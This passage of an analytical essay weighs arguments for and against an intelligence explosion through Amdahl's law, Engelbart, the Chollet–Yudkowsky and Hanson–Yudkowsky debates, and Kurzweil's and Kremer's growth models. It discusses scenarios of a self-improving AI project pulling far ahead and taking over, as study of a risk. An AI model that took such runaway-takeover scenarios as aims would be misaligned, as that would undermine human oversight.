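A new version makes the five weeks of work go 20 percent faster, which cuts them to about 4.2. The next version therefore takes 49.2 weeks instead of 50, and the team works about 1.7 percent faster overall. Another 20 percent improvement saves even less time, because that part of the work is already shorter. After ten of these improvements, the tools do their part six times as fast as at the start, but the project still takes almost 46 weeks. If the tools did their part instantly, it would take 45 weeks, and the team would be only about 11 percent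 faster than at the start.

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If *p* is the share of the original time that a tool affects, and the tool makes that share *s* times as fast, then:

*Overall speed = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)*

With *p* at 0.1 and *s* at 1.2, the result is 1.017. The table gives the results for other values.

| Share of the work the tool affects | That share goes 20% faster | That share goes ten times as fast | That share becomes instant |
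|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7% faster overall | 10% faster overall | 11% faster overall |
| 50% | 9% faster | 1.8 times as fast | 2 times as fast |
| 90% | 18% faster | 5.3 times as fast | 10 times as fast |
| 99% | 20% faster | 9.2 times as fast | 100 times as fast |

In the top row, even a very powerful tool speeds the team up only a little. In the bottom row, the 1 percent of work still done without the tool limits the team to at most a hundred times its original speed.

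Amdahl's law assumes that people go on doing the same work in the same proportions, and Engelbart's typewriter example is a good reason to doubt this. People with better tools attempt things they would not have tried before. Nobody could lay out a modern chip by hand, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the job the computer speeds up. The law limits how quickly a team can finish a given project, but not how good the result is.

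### What would make the loop stronger

The obvious remedy is to have the tools do a larger share of the work. In 1962, Engelbart described an architect who sits at a screen while a computer, his "clerk", draws the building from any angle and works out that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. But the architect thinks up the basic layouts before the clerk does anything. A tool that also proposed and judged layouts would move the work from the top rows of the table towards the bottom, as AI coding assistants have begun to do for programming.

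A project also has to produce most of the things its progress depends on. Yudkowsky pointed out that Engelbart's team relied on other companies for its chips and electricity, and its software did nothing to improve either. If a team creates only 1 percent of the progress it uses, making the team 50 percent more productive adds 0.5 percent to that progress. He contrasted this with an imaginary factory that could build anything from atoms, including its own parts and solar cells. Its owner would hardly need suppliers. An AI project that still bought its chips would be somewhere in between.

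Keeping the gains private would help a team get ahead, but it wouldn't strengthen the loop for everyone else. Engelbart meant to give his tools away in stages, whereas UberTool meant to keep its own private. Engelbart's failure to displace anyone is therefore weaker evidence than Hanson made it sound. Yudkowsky remarked that Engelbart had succeeded in one sense, since the mouse did take over the world, but only as part of ordinary economic growth. The 2008 exchange was mostly about whether one team would pull far ahead, which is a separate question from whether improvement speeds up.

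Even a system that can improve its own way of improving may eventually stall. In the 1980s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built Eurisko, a program that worked by rules of thumb and could rewrite them, including the rules for rewriting rules. It won a championship in the war game *Traveller* without having played a human before. Yudkowsky considered it more recursive than people or natural selection, yet it ran out of useful changes, even with Lenat's help. Yudkowsky thought it lacked the insight that lets people skip most of the bad options. Hanson replied that Lenat had his own explanation, which Hanson found quite plausible and which had led Lenat to start his next AI project, Cyc.

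Engelbart had clever people but a narrow self-improvement loop, while Eurisko had a nearly closed loop but very little intelligence. Yudkowsky's prediction concerns a system with both intelligence and a nearly closed loop, so these failures neither refute nor support it. His answer to Hanson is also conditional. He says things would be different if UberTool were itself a mind that could take over more and more of the outside world's intellectual work. That condition explains why Engelbart's team did not achieve runaway improvement, but it leaves open whether an AI could meet it, and Hanson was entitled to ask for evidence on that.

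The laboratory's history is also hard to interpret. A team that was rapidly becoming more productive should have found it easier to keep its funding, so losing it is some evidence that the loop was weak, but good laboratories lose funding for many reasons. Engelbart never gave up on the plan. *Bootstrapping Our Collective Intelligence* (Engelbart and Ruilifson, 1999) records a December 1998 Stanford symposium at which Paul Saffo introduced him as a man with thirty-year-old ideas that the industry still hadn't worked out how to use. An admirer could conclude that bootstrapping never had a proper trial, while a sceptic could conclude that the loop is slower than raising children if people need thirty years to take up one round of tools. One laboratory can't settle which of them is right, and it is even weaker evidence about a tool that does the inventing itself.

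## The case that civilisation already improves itself, without exploding

Engelbart tried to make one laboratory improve itself. François Chollet, the creator of the machine-learning library Keras, thinks civilisation as a whole has been doing this for a very long time, so anyone who wants to know how self-improving systems behave can simply look. He made the argument in a 2017 essay, first called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" and now better known as "The implausibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky answered it almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.)

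Chollet's argument comes down to six steps:

1. Intelligence always fits particular problems and surroundings, so improving a brain on its own achieves little.
2. People's surroundings limit what they achieve more than their brains do.
3. Most human problem-solving ability lies outside the brain, in books, computers, institutions and other people.
4. Civilisation uses all of this to build better tools and institutions, so it is already a recursively self-improving system.
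5. Such systems grow steadily, because when one part improves, another part starts to hold back the whole.
6. An AI will be one more part of civilisation, so it will add to this steady growth and will not break away from it.

The argument depends mostly on steps 4 and 5. A reader who thinks Chollet is wrong about minds could still accept that civilisation improves itself and has not exploded.

### Whether a better brain is enough

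Chollet compares improving only the brain to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt, which does not make the factory produce more. He also doubts that a newborn human brain in an octopus's body on the sea floor would last more than a few days, because it comes prepared for hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes on a moving head. In his view, human intelligence is specialised for being human, just as an octopus's is for being an octopus, and general intelligence does not exist.

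He supports this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that "all possible problems" includes worlds without any patterns, where a coin that has landed heads a thousand times is still equally likely to land heads or tails. Our world has patterns, so some methods are more general than others.

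His example is a set of methods for predicting a coin. One always gives heads a 73 percent chance. That is ideal for a coin that really lands heads 73 percent of the time, and bad for most others. A better method, Laplace's rule of succession, learns from what it has seen. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives:

*Chance of heads next = (M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2)*

Laplace's rule starts by giving heads a probability of one half. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives 151 ÷ 227, or about 67 percent. On the 73 percent coin it soon does nearly as well as the specialised method, and it can learn any other bias too. But if the coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, the rule only learns that a third of the throws are heads, while a person notices the pattern and predicts every throw. Something else could be more general than people, just as people are more general than Laplace's rule.

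This answers the theorem. In a later interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *François Chollet*, Chollet allowed that every intelligent system has some degree of generality, though he still thought all of them specialised. Step 1 survives only as the more modest claim that any mind needs some experience of a new task before doing it well. Yudkowsky agrees, but points out that needing some experience differs from needing decades of it.

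Hanson gave another argument against the idea of general intelligence in a 2011 blog post, "The Betterness Explosion". He imagined someone who discovers a general theory of betterness, uses it to become better at everything, including improving the theory, and soon makes the whole world much better. Nobody expects this, because "better" covers many things that people have to improve separately. Hanson suspected that "intelligence" is likewise a label for many mental abilities.

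The parody is an effective objection to the idea that a single discovery will raise every ability at once. It is less effective against the idea that a program could improve its abilities one at a time but very quickly. Large language models have also made the parody a little less convincing, because one way of training them has raised many abilities together.

### Why clever people have not made themselves cleverer

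Chollet argues that if achievement depended mainly on intelligence, people with exceptionally high IQs would solve problems nobody else could and gain exceptional power, but most of them don't. On the podcast he gave the example of Einstein, a genius who succeeded because he came across a big problem at the right time. Otherwise, he might have stayed a patent clerk. Chollet thinks many people with similar ability probably go unnoticed today.

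The economist Bryan Caplan made a related objection in a 2013 Econlib post about the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. He argued that adults with high IQs do not usually get smarter as they age, and that even those who spend their lives studying intelligence do not seem to. "If they can't do it, who can?" he asked. He added that self-reinforcing processes in the real world eventually level off. Caplan thought Yudkowsky's fallback was to claim that this time is different, which Caplan said he would believe when he saw it.

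Caplan's readers gave two contradictory replies to his observation that clever people don't improve themselves. Some said that they do, by learning how to study, using pencil and paper or working in better organisations. Others agreed that they don't, but said this was irrelevant to machines, because a machine could edit its code and nobody can edit a brain. Anyone who gives the first reply also accepts Chollet's view that self-improvement is common and usually undramatic.

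The second reply is stronger. The creatures Caplan observed don't change how they think, but they have no means of doing so. His observation would count against machine self-improvement only if they failed for another reason, such as intelligence being no help in finding ways to increase intelligence, and it can't show which reason is right. One reader asked whether Caplan would also have waited to see the first atomic bomb before believing one was possible.

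Yudkowsky replies to Chollet that people differ very little from one another. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than average or ten thousand times faster. He can't have had much new mental machinery either, because sexual reproduction reshuffles genes. If an ability needs ten genes, each carried by half the population, only about one person in a thousand will have all ten. That is too few for natural selection to favour any of the genes strongly, so complicated machinery evolves only when nearly everyone already has most of it. The best chimpanzee's inability to build a rocket doesn't show that no human could build one.

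Chollet's observation that more intelligence does not bring proportionately more achievement is therefore true, but it covers only the human range. A separate dispute is whether the gap between chimpanzees and humans shows that larger differences in brains matter more, or only that humans have culture.

### Whether only a civilisation could build a better mind

Chollet accepts that people may eventually build an AI more intelligent than any individual. But he argues that this AI could not then build a better one by itself, "no more than any of us can". Building one takes a civilisation, with countless people contributing over a very long time.

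Yudkowsky thinks this argument depends on a general claim that no single agent can get much further on a problem than civilisation has. He thinks Go disproves that claim. People built up their knowledge of Go over many generations through play, records and teaching, and even a very talented person who had to reinvent that knowledge alone could not beat a professional. AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with no human games, surpassed all human players after playing itself for three days. He also cites a chess match that Garry Kasparov won against thousands of people who coordinated online, led by four masters. Yudkowsky concludes that many human brains often combine badly because speech connects them so slowly.

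Neither example is much like research. A game of Go takes little computing power to play. Chess is hard for a crowd to play well, since one muddled move can spoil a good plan, whereas thousands of scientists can work on separate problems and keep only what succeeds. AlphaGo Zero also ran on chips and software that civilisation had made. Still, the examples show that Chollet's general claim is false. To defend it for AI in particular, he would have to explain why building AI is unlike playing Go. He could reasonably start with the lack of an automatic test for good research.

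Ted Chiang defended a version of Chollet's position in his 2021 *New Yorker* essay "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter". He thinks that civilisation can bootstrap itself, because people use old inventions to make new ones, but that this has never depended on individuals making themselves more intelligent. He adds to Chollet's argument that one machine as capable as a person would be just one more inventor in a very large population, so it should not be expected to change much. The weak point is the assumption that there would be only one, since an operator can copy the machine as many times as there are computers to run it.

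Hall started from the same point ten years before Chollet and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. By 2007, so many learning programs had stopped improving that AI researchers called the hope of building one that improves itself without limit the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall asked whether anything has that ability, and found the best example in the scientific community. Individual scientists forget, become set in their ways, grow old and die, but there seems to be no limit to what science as a whole can learn. If people can build a machine with human intelligence, they can build many and connect them as scientists are connected.

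Hall agrees with Chollet that the self-improving system is the community, not the brain. But he describes its past growth as exponential, and he thinks a community of machines could improve itself without limit. He writes that these machines would differ from people "quantitatively and not qualitatively".

Hall did expect the process to start slowly, because it would need a community of machines at the level of research scientists. He also predicted that the first human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, because automatic programming was among the least developed parts of the field. He was wrong about that. In May 2026 Anthropic claimed that its model Claude had written 80 percent of the company's merged code. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) repeats the figure, though the essay is sceptical of the whole idea. Programming is the skill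 most useful for building AI, so one of Hall's reasons for expecting a slow start no longer holds, though the process would still need a community of research-level machines.

### Intel, iron and other things that help make themselves

Chollet lists several self-improving systems besides science. Better manufacturing robots can make still better ones. A larger empire has more soldiers to conquer territory with, and an investor with more money can make more money.

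The software engineer Ramez Naam gave a more detailed example in 2010, which Vinding quotes in *When Machines Improve Machines*. Intel uses teams of people and computers to design microprocessors, and its chips improve its ability to design new ones. With faster chips, the engineers can run more sophisticated simulations, and the design software can take over more of the work from the hundreds of people on each chip. Naam calls such organisations superhuman intelligences because they do things that no unaided person could. Yet Intel's growth was slowing, and so was Google's, in revenue, staff and servers.

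Intel is a useful example because its feedback is real and runs through design work, as in Good's argument. But Naam measures sales, and Good's argument is about how fast designs improve. Sales can level off because a company has run out of customers, even while its chips get better every year. Chips improved at a roughly constant percentage rate for decades, which is why Hall could extrapolate a thousandfold gain in ten years. This makes Intel a poor example of linear progress. Its feedback loop helped sustain very fast exponential growth, though it did not raise the percentage rate.

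Vinding adds that Intel is only a tiny part of the world economy and depends entirely on the rest of it. Even if a million times as many agents began writing better software tomorrow, they would soon run short of hardware and energy, and the industries that supply both would have to expand. He concludes that asking whether intelligence can explode is basically asking whether the economy can. This improves on Chollet's version by naming the likely bottlenecks. It also makes the conclusion less certain because, as Vinding admits, the world economy's growth rate has risen sharply before.

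Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (November 2026) accepts nearly all of these examples but argues that machines could still do something new. It calls it weak recursion when a technology is an important input to making more and better versions of itself. Metalsmiths used iron tools to produce iron, and railways carried the materials for more railways. This is normal in the history of technology, and AI has been part of it for years. Strong recursion, in which a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor by itself, has never happened. People don't do it either, since they pass on knowledge but don't design their children's brains.

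The author works at OpenAI, which has an interest in making its use of AI to improve AI look normal. The distinction is still useful. According to the essay, even weak recursion alone could soon make AI improve faster than ever before.

### Whether science really grows in a straight line

Chollet writes that civilisation's progress is "measurably linear", and that no complex system in the real world grows by a constant percentage. He judges that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, and that mathematics is not advancing much faster than it did in 1920.

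Yudkowsky thought the claim about percentages was so odd that a glance at world GDP was enough to refute it, and he was right, at least about the economy. But Chollet gave a better version of the claim on the podcast. He argued that people who say science is growing exponentially usually count papers or patents, which measure effort. He cited work in which Michael Nielsen asked experts to rate the importance of major discoveries over the last century or so. In physics, biology and medicine, the total importance of the discoveries was about the same in each period. A constant rate of discovery means that knowledge grows by the same amount each year, even though the number of scientists and the computing power they use have grown exponentially.

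The two men are partly talking about different quantities. GDP measures what people produce and buy, and it can double because more people use an old discovery. Expert ratings measure how impressive a discovery is, which has no unit. A physicist may rank a finding from 1920 and another from 1980 as equally important even if the second lets people solve far more problems. Neither clearly measures the ability to design the next machine, which Good's argument depends on.

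Other sceptics don't accept that scientific progress is linear. In *On the impossibility of intelligence explosion*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017) agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains a person's influence, but he thinks science has been accelerating because scientists use its results to make more progress. For example, quantum physics helps engineers build computers, which run simulations for physicists. Barak also thinks a simulated population of average people, larger and faster than the real one, would speed up discovery.

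Yudkowsky broadly agrees that science has not sped up recently, but he blames human bureaucracies, which he would not expect to hamper a single unified agent. He offers no evidence for this explanation in the reply. It may well be partly true, but a company that runs a hundred thousand AI researchers will also have to divide computing power among them, and may need some bureaucracy to do so.

Chollet suggests on the podcast that progress stays linear because the scientific community expects it to. If people invest less and progress slows, easier discoveries remain for someone to make, so effort adjusts as it would in a market. This explanation causes some trouble for his argument, because it means the linear trend partly reflects how much effort people choose to make. The trend would then be weak evidence about a company that kept increasing its effort after it had met everyone's expectations.

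### The part that stayed the same

Yudkowsky's most important reply rests on his earlier point that human progress has not changed the brain's design. Steady growth under those conditions is weak evidence of what would happen if the mind's design improved too.

Chollet denies that brains were ever "a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. Yudkowsky tests this by imagining AI researchers whose minds run a thousand times faster, with access to computers but not to new physics or biology experiments. He guesses that progress would be only fifty times faster, since the researchers would still have to wait for their programs to run. By Amdahl's law, a fiftyfold gain would mean that thinking takes up about 98 percent of the time in AI research, which seems high for a field that spends so much on computing. If thinking took up half the time, even infinitely fast researchers would only double the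 pace. Even a modest speed-up would refute Chollet's claim, and faster minds would surely produce one, but an explosion would require a much larger speed-up.

Chollet's own list of bottlenecks helps Yudkowsky's case. As a field grows, newcomers have to study longer before they can contribute, they specialise more narrowly, and they spend more time keeping up with one another. Chollet presents these as bottlenecks for any self-improving system, but they come largely from the limits of brains. Knowledge takes years to learn because, as Yudkowsky writes, every child has to "start over from scratch instead of copying and pasting the knowledge". A program that could copy what another had learned would escape much of this. Chollet also mentions that the easy experiments have been done and the next ones need far more expensive equipment. Copying won't remove that bottleneck, because it doesn't come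 from the limits of brains.

A defender of continuity can reasonably reply that the brain is the only part of the system that stayed the same. Writing, printing, schools and computers transformed the rest, and far more people now do research than in any earlier century. If those changes together didn't cause runaway growth, that is some evidence that changing one more part won't either. The evidence is weak if the brain is the part that holds everything else back, and Yudkowsky doesn't establish in his reply whether it is. He says he is judging Chollet's arguments, not making the full case for an explosion.

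Chollet appears to have kept his view but now states it more cautiously. On the podcast he called recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" and allowed that something like an explosion might happen, to some extent, within one specific field. He said science was a good model for a self-improving AI, but that this was an intuition he was not trying to prove. More recently he has emphasised a different argument. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience into knowledge it can use in new situations, and thinks people are already near the best possible efficiency. If so, machines could gain a great deal from speed and memory but not much from learning more efficiently.

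Ndea, the company he founded with Mike Knoop, aims to build AI that keeps improving on its own with "no bottlenecks in sight", according to Kowatek's *Forget Nvidia*. That is hard to reconcile with his essay's main point, that there is always another bottleneck, though a company slogan doesn't necessarily mean he has changed his mind.

### From "nothing new" to "no explosion"

Chollet's examples support the conclusion that machine self-improvement is the same kind of process as the growth of science or industry, and also the conclusion that it will not explode. The first does not imply the second. A nuclear reactor and a nuclear bomb both run on a chain reaction in which neutrons release more neutrons, but only the bomb explodes. Yudkowsky uses the bomb to make this point. He agrees that the world is full of self-improvement if any feedback loop counts, but he argues that some loops run much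 faster than others, and this difference of degree is enough for his point.

Chollet can get from one conclusion to the other only by assuming that the new loop will be about as weak as the old ones. An invented example shows why this assumption matters. Suppose each discovery in a field takes twice as much research as the one before, and a hundred researchers make the first discovery in ten years. If governments and companies double the number of researchers every ten years, the field makes one discovery per decade for as long as the doubling continues. Chollet sees science this way, with effort growing exponentially and results growing linearly.

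Now suppose AI systems do all the research, nobody adds more from outside, and each discovery makes the systems better at research. The second discovery still takes twice as much work as the first.

| Each discovery makes the researchers | Time for the first discovery | Second | Third | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as productive | 10 years | 13.3 years | 17.8 years | Progress keeps slowing |
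| 2 times as productive | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years | Progress stays steady |
| 3 times as productive | 10 years | 6.7 years | 4.4 years | Progress runs away, within 30 years on paper |

Discoveries get harder at the same rate in every row. The historical record shows how fast they get harder, which is valuable evidence against an explosion. But past discoveries have only slightly improved the researchers themselves, so we can't use the record to determine which row AI research belongs in.

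Chollet argues that a new bottleneck always appears. He compares a self-improving system to a device that accelerates more the faster it accelerates. Air resistance would limit its speed, and without air, the speed of light would. This is true, but the speed of light is a very high limit. Yudkowsky makes the same objection with a supernova, whose heat is finite but still far too great for a fireproof suit to protect anyone. He also points out that people deliberately work around bottlenecks and often succeed, which in his view is why the world economy is still growing and did not run out of wheat in the year 1200. Even if growth must stop somewhere, the limit for AI systems could be just above human ability or very far beyond it.

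The sceptics' argument is stronger when they drop the universal rule and name a particular constraint, as Vinding does with hardware and energy, because other people can then measure it. Naam has also moved in this direction. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September 2026, he no longer relies on the example of Intel and estimates that the AI feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

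## The case for one continuous history that keeps accelerating

Chollet sees steady growth in civilisation's past. Others who also treat machine self-improvement as the latest stage of an old process look further back and see growth that keeps speeding up, from hunting to farming to factories. They take this continuity as a reason to expect an explosion. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and Robin Hanson both argue this way, from very different evidence. The economist Michael Kremer's model is about population, not machines, but it gives the clearest account of why growth sped up.

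### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, treats biology and technology as a single evolutionary process. Each stage produces more capable methods, which make the next stage faster. Primitive cells took billions of years to evolve, the main animal body plans took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands. Then a species that could reason and had opposable thumbs began to advance through tools instead of genes. The first tools took tens of thousands of years to develop, but by the year 1000 a fundamental change took only a century or two. Kurzweil expects thinking machines to be the next stage. He says the result will still be a human civilisation, because human civilisation already consists of people and their machines.

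He adds a second feedback loop, in which people invest more in a technology as it gets cheaper and more useful, so its growth rate rises too. Any one method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches its limit, but he expects another to replace it.

Kurzweil estimated that the rate of progress was doubling every decade. If the first decade of this century brought twenty years' worth of progress at the rate of 2000, the second brought forty, and so on, the whole century would bring about 20,000 years' worth. He thinks the curve has no mathematical break and would only seem to have one to people who could no longer keep up.

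Kurzweil's best evidence comes from 49 calculators and computers built during the twentieth century. Their speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. This acceleration is real and measurable, but it covers only one technology over one century. To extend the curve back to cells and stone tools, he needs a list of milestones.

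### Whether the milestones fit because someone chose them

Critics said that Kurzweil had picked milestones that fell on his line. He replied (Kurzweil, 2006) that he had then taken fourteen lists from other sources, including Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and found much the same line. Most of the lists' compilers had not been thinking about acceleration.

In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006), the physicist who had collected those lists, criticizes Kurzweil's use of them. He explains that two of the fourteen were not independent, since one had reached him without dates, so he supplied them, and the other consisted of his own guesses. One of the weaker sources was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. Kurzweil then added a fifteenth list, an average of thirteen of the others, and counted it as another independent source.

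Even better lists would be skewed towards recent events, because people know recent history in more detail. Someone might name the telephone, the aeroplane and the computer from a single century, but only one or two events from a hundred thousand years of the Stone Age. The gaps between milestones on the list would then shrink towards the present even if progress had been steady.

Modis thinks all natural growth follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. He looked at world population, American oil production and the number of transistors on Intel's chips, and estimated that each began to look explosive at between 3 and 28 percent of its final level. If progress in general is at that point now, he argues, it can grow by less than another hundredfold. But Modis says that the point where a curve "looks explosive" depends on the observer, and the final level for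 transistors was only a forecast.

The two curves also imply different dates for the next milestones. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, an update to a 2002 article, Modis writes that the exponential trend required new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018. He sees none, and his S-curve puts the next one around 2033. Someone who counts the smartphone or deep learning as a milestone would disagree, and there is no accepted way to settle the question.

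### Kremer's model: more people, more ideas

Population is easier to count than milestones. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combines two old ideas. First, more people produce more inventions, because each person has some chance of inventing something and everybody can use an invention once it exists. Second, better technology feeds more people. For most of history, a better plough led to more farmers, not richer ones. In symbols:

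*Growth rate of technology = g × population*

*Growth rate of population = growth rate of technology ÷ (1 − α)*

Here *g* is one person's productivity at inventing, and *1 − α* is the share of output that comes from land, which Kremer generously puts at a third. At that share, a 1 percent improvement in technology supports 3 percent more people. The two equations together imply that the population's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size, so growth is super-exponential.

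The table shows some of Kremer's estimates. The last column follows from the growth rates.

| Date | People (millions) | Yearly growth over the following period | Years to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% | 233,000 |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 15,400 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 1,240 |
| 1700 | 610 | 0.33% | 209 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 120 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 83 |
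| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.02% | 34 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.81% | 38 |

Across 37 periods, each extra billion people was associated with population growth about half a percentage point a year faster. The long trend is clear, although the Black Death and the Mongol conquests stopped growth for two centuries.

The early figures are very uncertain. Kremer points out that random errors would hide the pattern, because underestimating the population at one date makes the growth that follows look too fast. He also thinks the historians who compiled his main data had a different pattern in mind, with population jumping after a great invention and then levelling off. But in the forum discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, one commenter who had published a much more elaborate statistical model wrote that the data are so bad that the mathematics may add little to a verbal debate.

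Kremer's other test relies less on those numbers. When the ice melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If larger populations invent more, the larger regions should have pulled ahead. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas and then Australia. Tasmania lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and its people had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer calculates that chance alone would produce this order once in 120 times. The regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals people could domesticate, so population may not be the whole explanation.

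Kremer's model matters for the argument about brains. Growth in the model speeds up enormously without anyone getting cleverer, because ideas lead to more people, who can have more ideas.

### Why the relation broke

Population growth stopped accelerating in the 1960s, which Kremer explains with the same model. As technology improved faster, population could not grow quickly enough to use up the gains, so income per person rose. Families have more children as their incomes rise from a low level, but fewer as incomes rise further, partly because an hour of childcare costs more in lost wages, especially as women's pay rises, and partly because of education.

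Three electrical engineers had fitted a similar curve in 1960 without considering family size. They predicted, presumably as a joke, that the world's population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

So only one link in the loop failed, the link from better technology to more people. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* suggests that this limit might not apply where machines can replace human labour. A company that can afford more machine researchers can build them. Kremer's model gives good reason to expect the acceleration to resume if machines can do the research, but it gives no reason to think they can.

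### Hanson's growth modes

The world economy has sped up too. Open Philanthropy notes that output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while the earliest doublings must have taken millennia. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes this history as a series of growth modes. Within each mode, the economy doubles at regular intervals, and every so often a much faster mode takes over.

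| Mode | Time to double | Doublings so far |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 224,000 years | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 7.6 |
| Industry | about 15 years now, heading towards 6.3 | more than 9.2 |

Hanson's curve fits the data with an average error of 1.7 percent, against 10 percent for a single curve that accelerates smoothly to infinity. But his curve has more adjustable parameters, so it should fit better. His early data also come largely from the same population estimates as Kremer's. Kremer's tests don't settle whether industry was a separate step, because he finds no break in 1800 when he uses all his data but finds one if he stops at 1960.

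An invented example shows how an economy's growth rate can step up even though each sector keeps growing at its own constant rate. Suppose a farming economy of size 1,000 doubles every 900 years, and a new industrial sector of size 1 doubles every 15 years. At first the whole economy grows by 0.08 percent a year, and nobody looking at the total would notice the new sector. The growth rate is still only 0.2 percent after 75 years, but it reaches 2.3 percent after 150 years, when the two sectors are about equal in size, and 4.7 percent after 300 years.

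A process can therefore keep the same mechanism and still speed up or slow down abruptly. Kremer's loop slowed down in the 1960s, so a continuous mechanism does not guarantee acceleration.

### What a next mode would look like

Hanson gave rounder figures in *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 essay in IEEE Spectrum. Farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 60 times as fast as farming. Each change took less time than the old economy needed to double. If the next jump were as large, he writes, the economy would double in a week to a month. His range seems to start from the faster doubling time of about six years, since starting from 15 years would give three weeks to three months.

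If the change came as gradually as the Industrial Revolution, then about three years after anyone noticed something unusual, the economy would double within a year. Two years later it might be a million times larger.

Hanson admits that this sounds preposterous. He is extrapolating from only two jumps, so he tested how well the method would have worked on earlier data. Using data only up to 1900, his preferred model would have predicted 22-fold growth in the twentieth century instead of the actual 37-fold. It got the industrial doubling time nearly right, but it predicted that industry would overtake farming in 2060, forty years later than the estimate from the full data. He concludes that estimates of timing are less reliable than estimates of speed. He also reports in IEEE Spectrum that world growth was roughly steady between 1950 and 2003, with little sign of a new acceleration.

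Hanson considers the obvious objection that machines have been replacing and helping workers for centuries without causing an explosion. He answers that most machines have done part of a job and made the human part more valuable. For example, a car factory needed designers, and its machines raised their pay. If machines became able to do nearly all mental work at about the same time, they would replace workers instead. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so this would affect far more of the economy than a cheaper way of manufacturing.

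Growth would then speed up because people could build capable machines much faster than they can raise and educate children. Hanson thinks this alone could double or quadruple growth rates. Computers would also keep getting cheaper, and a larger computer industry would improve them faster. None of this requires machines to become more intelligent than people. In 2008 Hanson expected the first such machines to be copies of human brains, which now looks like a poor guess, but his economic argument applies to any machine that can do the jobs.

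### One project or the whole economy

Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought a sudden change was possible, but disagreed about whether one project would get most of the benefit. In 2008 Hanson listed conditions that help one competitor pull far ahead: success depends on a few crucial choices, each win makes the next easier, and rivals can't learn what the leader is doing (Hanson and Yudkowsky). For example, the form of life that includes humans seems to have eliminated all trace of any other on Earth. The gains from farming and industry spread much more evenly, which Hanson thinks was mainly because information leaked more easily by then.

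Yudkowsky accepted the list but added "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round. He thought this helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's laboratory didn't. He also expected AI projects with conflicting values to share less than Engelbart did with fellow scientists. Hanson said he wasn't sure he understood recursivity, and didn't see why early wins would help an AI more than they would help a human team.

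The history of farming and industry supports Hanson, but leaked discoveries help rivals less when growth is fast. Suppose rivals need six months to copy a discovery. In that time, a leader that doubles its abilities every 15 years improves by about 2 percent, while one that doubles them every month improves 64-fold. For the gains to spread as evenly as before, copying would have to speed up as much as growth does.

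### What education contributed

Schooling's effect is hard to see in the long record of population growth. That growth sped up for thousands of years when hardly anyone could read, and Kremer's model can match most of that history without including education.

Education's part in the Industrial Revolution is more contested. England made school attendance compulsory only in 1880, about a century after its factories began to spread, so mass schooling did not start the process there. Apprenticeships, or the small number of people who could read technical books, may still have contributed a lot. Hanson finds a hint of this in the number of scientific journals, which has doubled about every 15 years since 1750. The world economy still took around a century to double in 1750, but it later reached the same pace as the journals. He suggests, though only weakly, that networks of specialists who share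 knowledge drive industrial growth. He also reports that the number of important discoveries doubled every 20 years and the number of American engineers every 10, which makes the match between journals and the economy less striking.

Education probably did more to spread inventions than to start the acceleration. Kremer, for example, thinks Belgium is rich because its people and institutions can use what others have invented, not because Belgians invented much themselves. School enrolment grew enormously around the world after 1950, while economic growth stayed roughly steady. Growth might have slowed without the extra pupils, but they did not visibly speed it up. If education also leads people to have fewer children, as Kremer allows, it helped to end the acceleration in population.

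## Whether ability lies in brains or in culture and tools

In Kremer's model, people invent faster and faster for thousands of years with much the same brains. Yudkowsky thinks those unchanged brains are the most important part of the process. If most human ability lies in shared knowledge and tools, a better brain adds little by itself, and education is the main way a civilisation improves itself. But if most of it lies in the brain, education makes only a small difference, while a machine that could redesign its own mind would be changing the main source of its ability.

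### Ability as mastery of tools

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) and a later guide to it, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that human intelligence is special because people have mastered their tools. They deny that biology limits what people can do. They count AI among these tools, so a better AI can improve the performance of people as well as machines.

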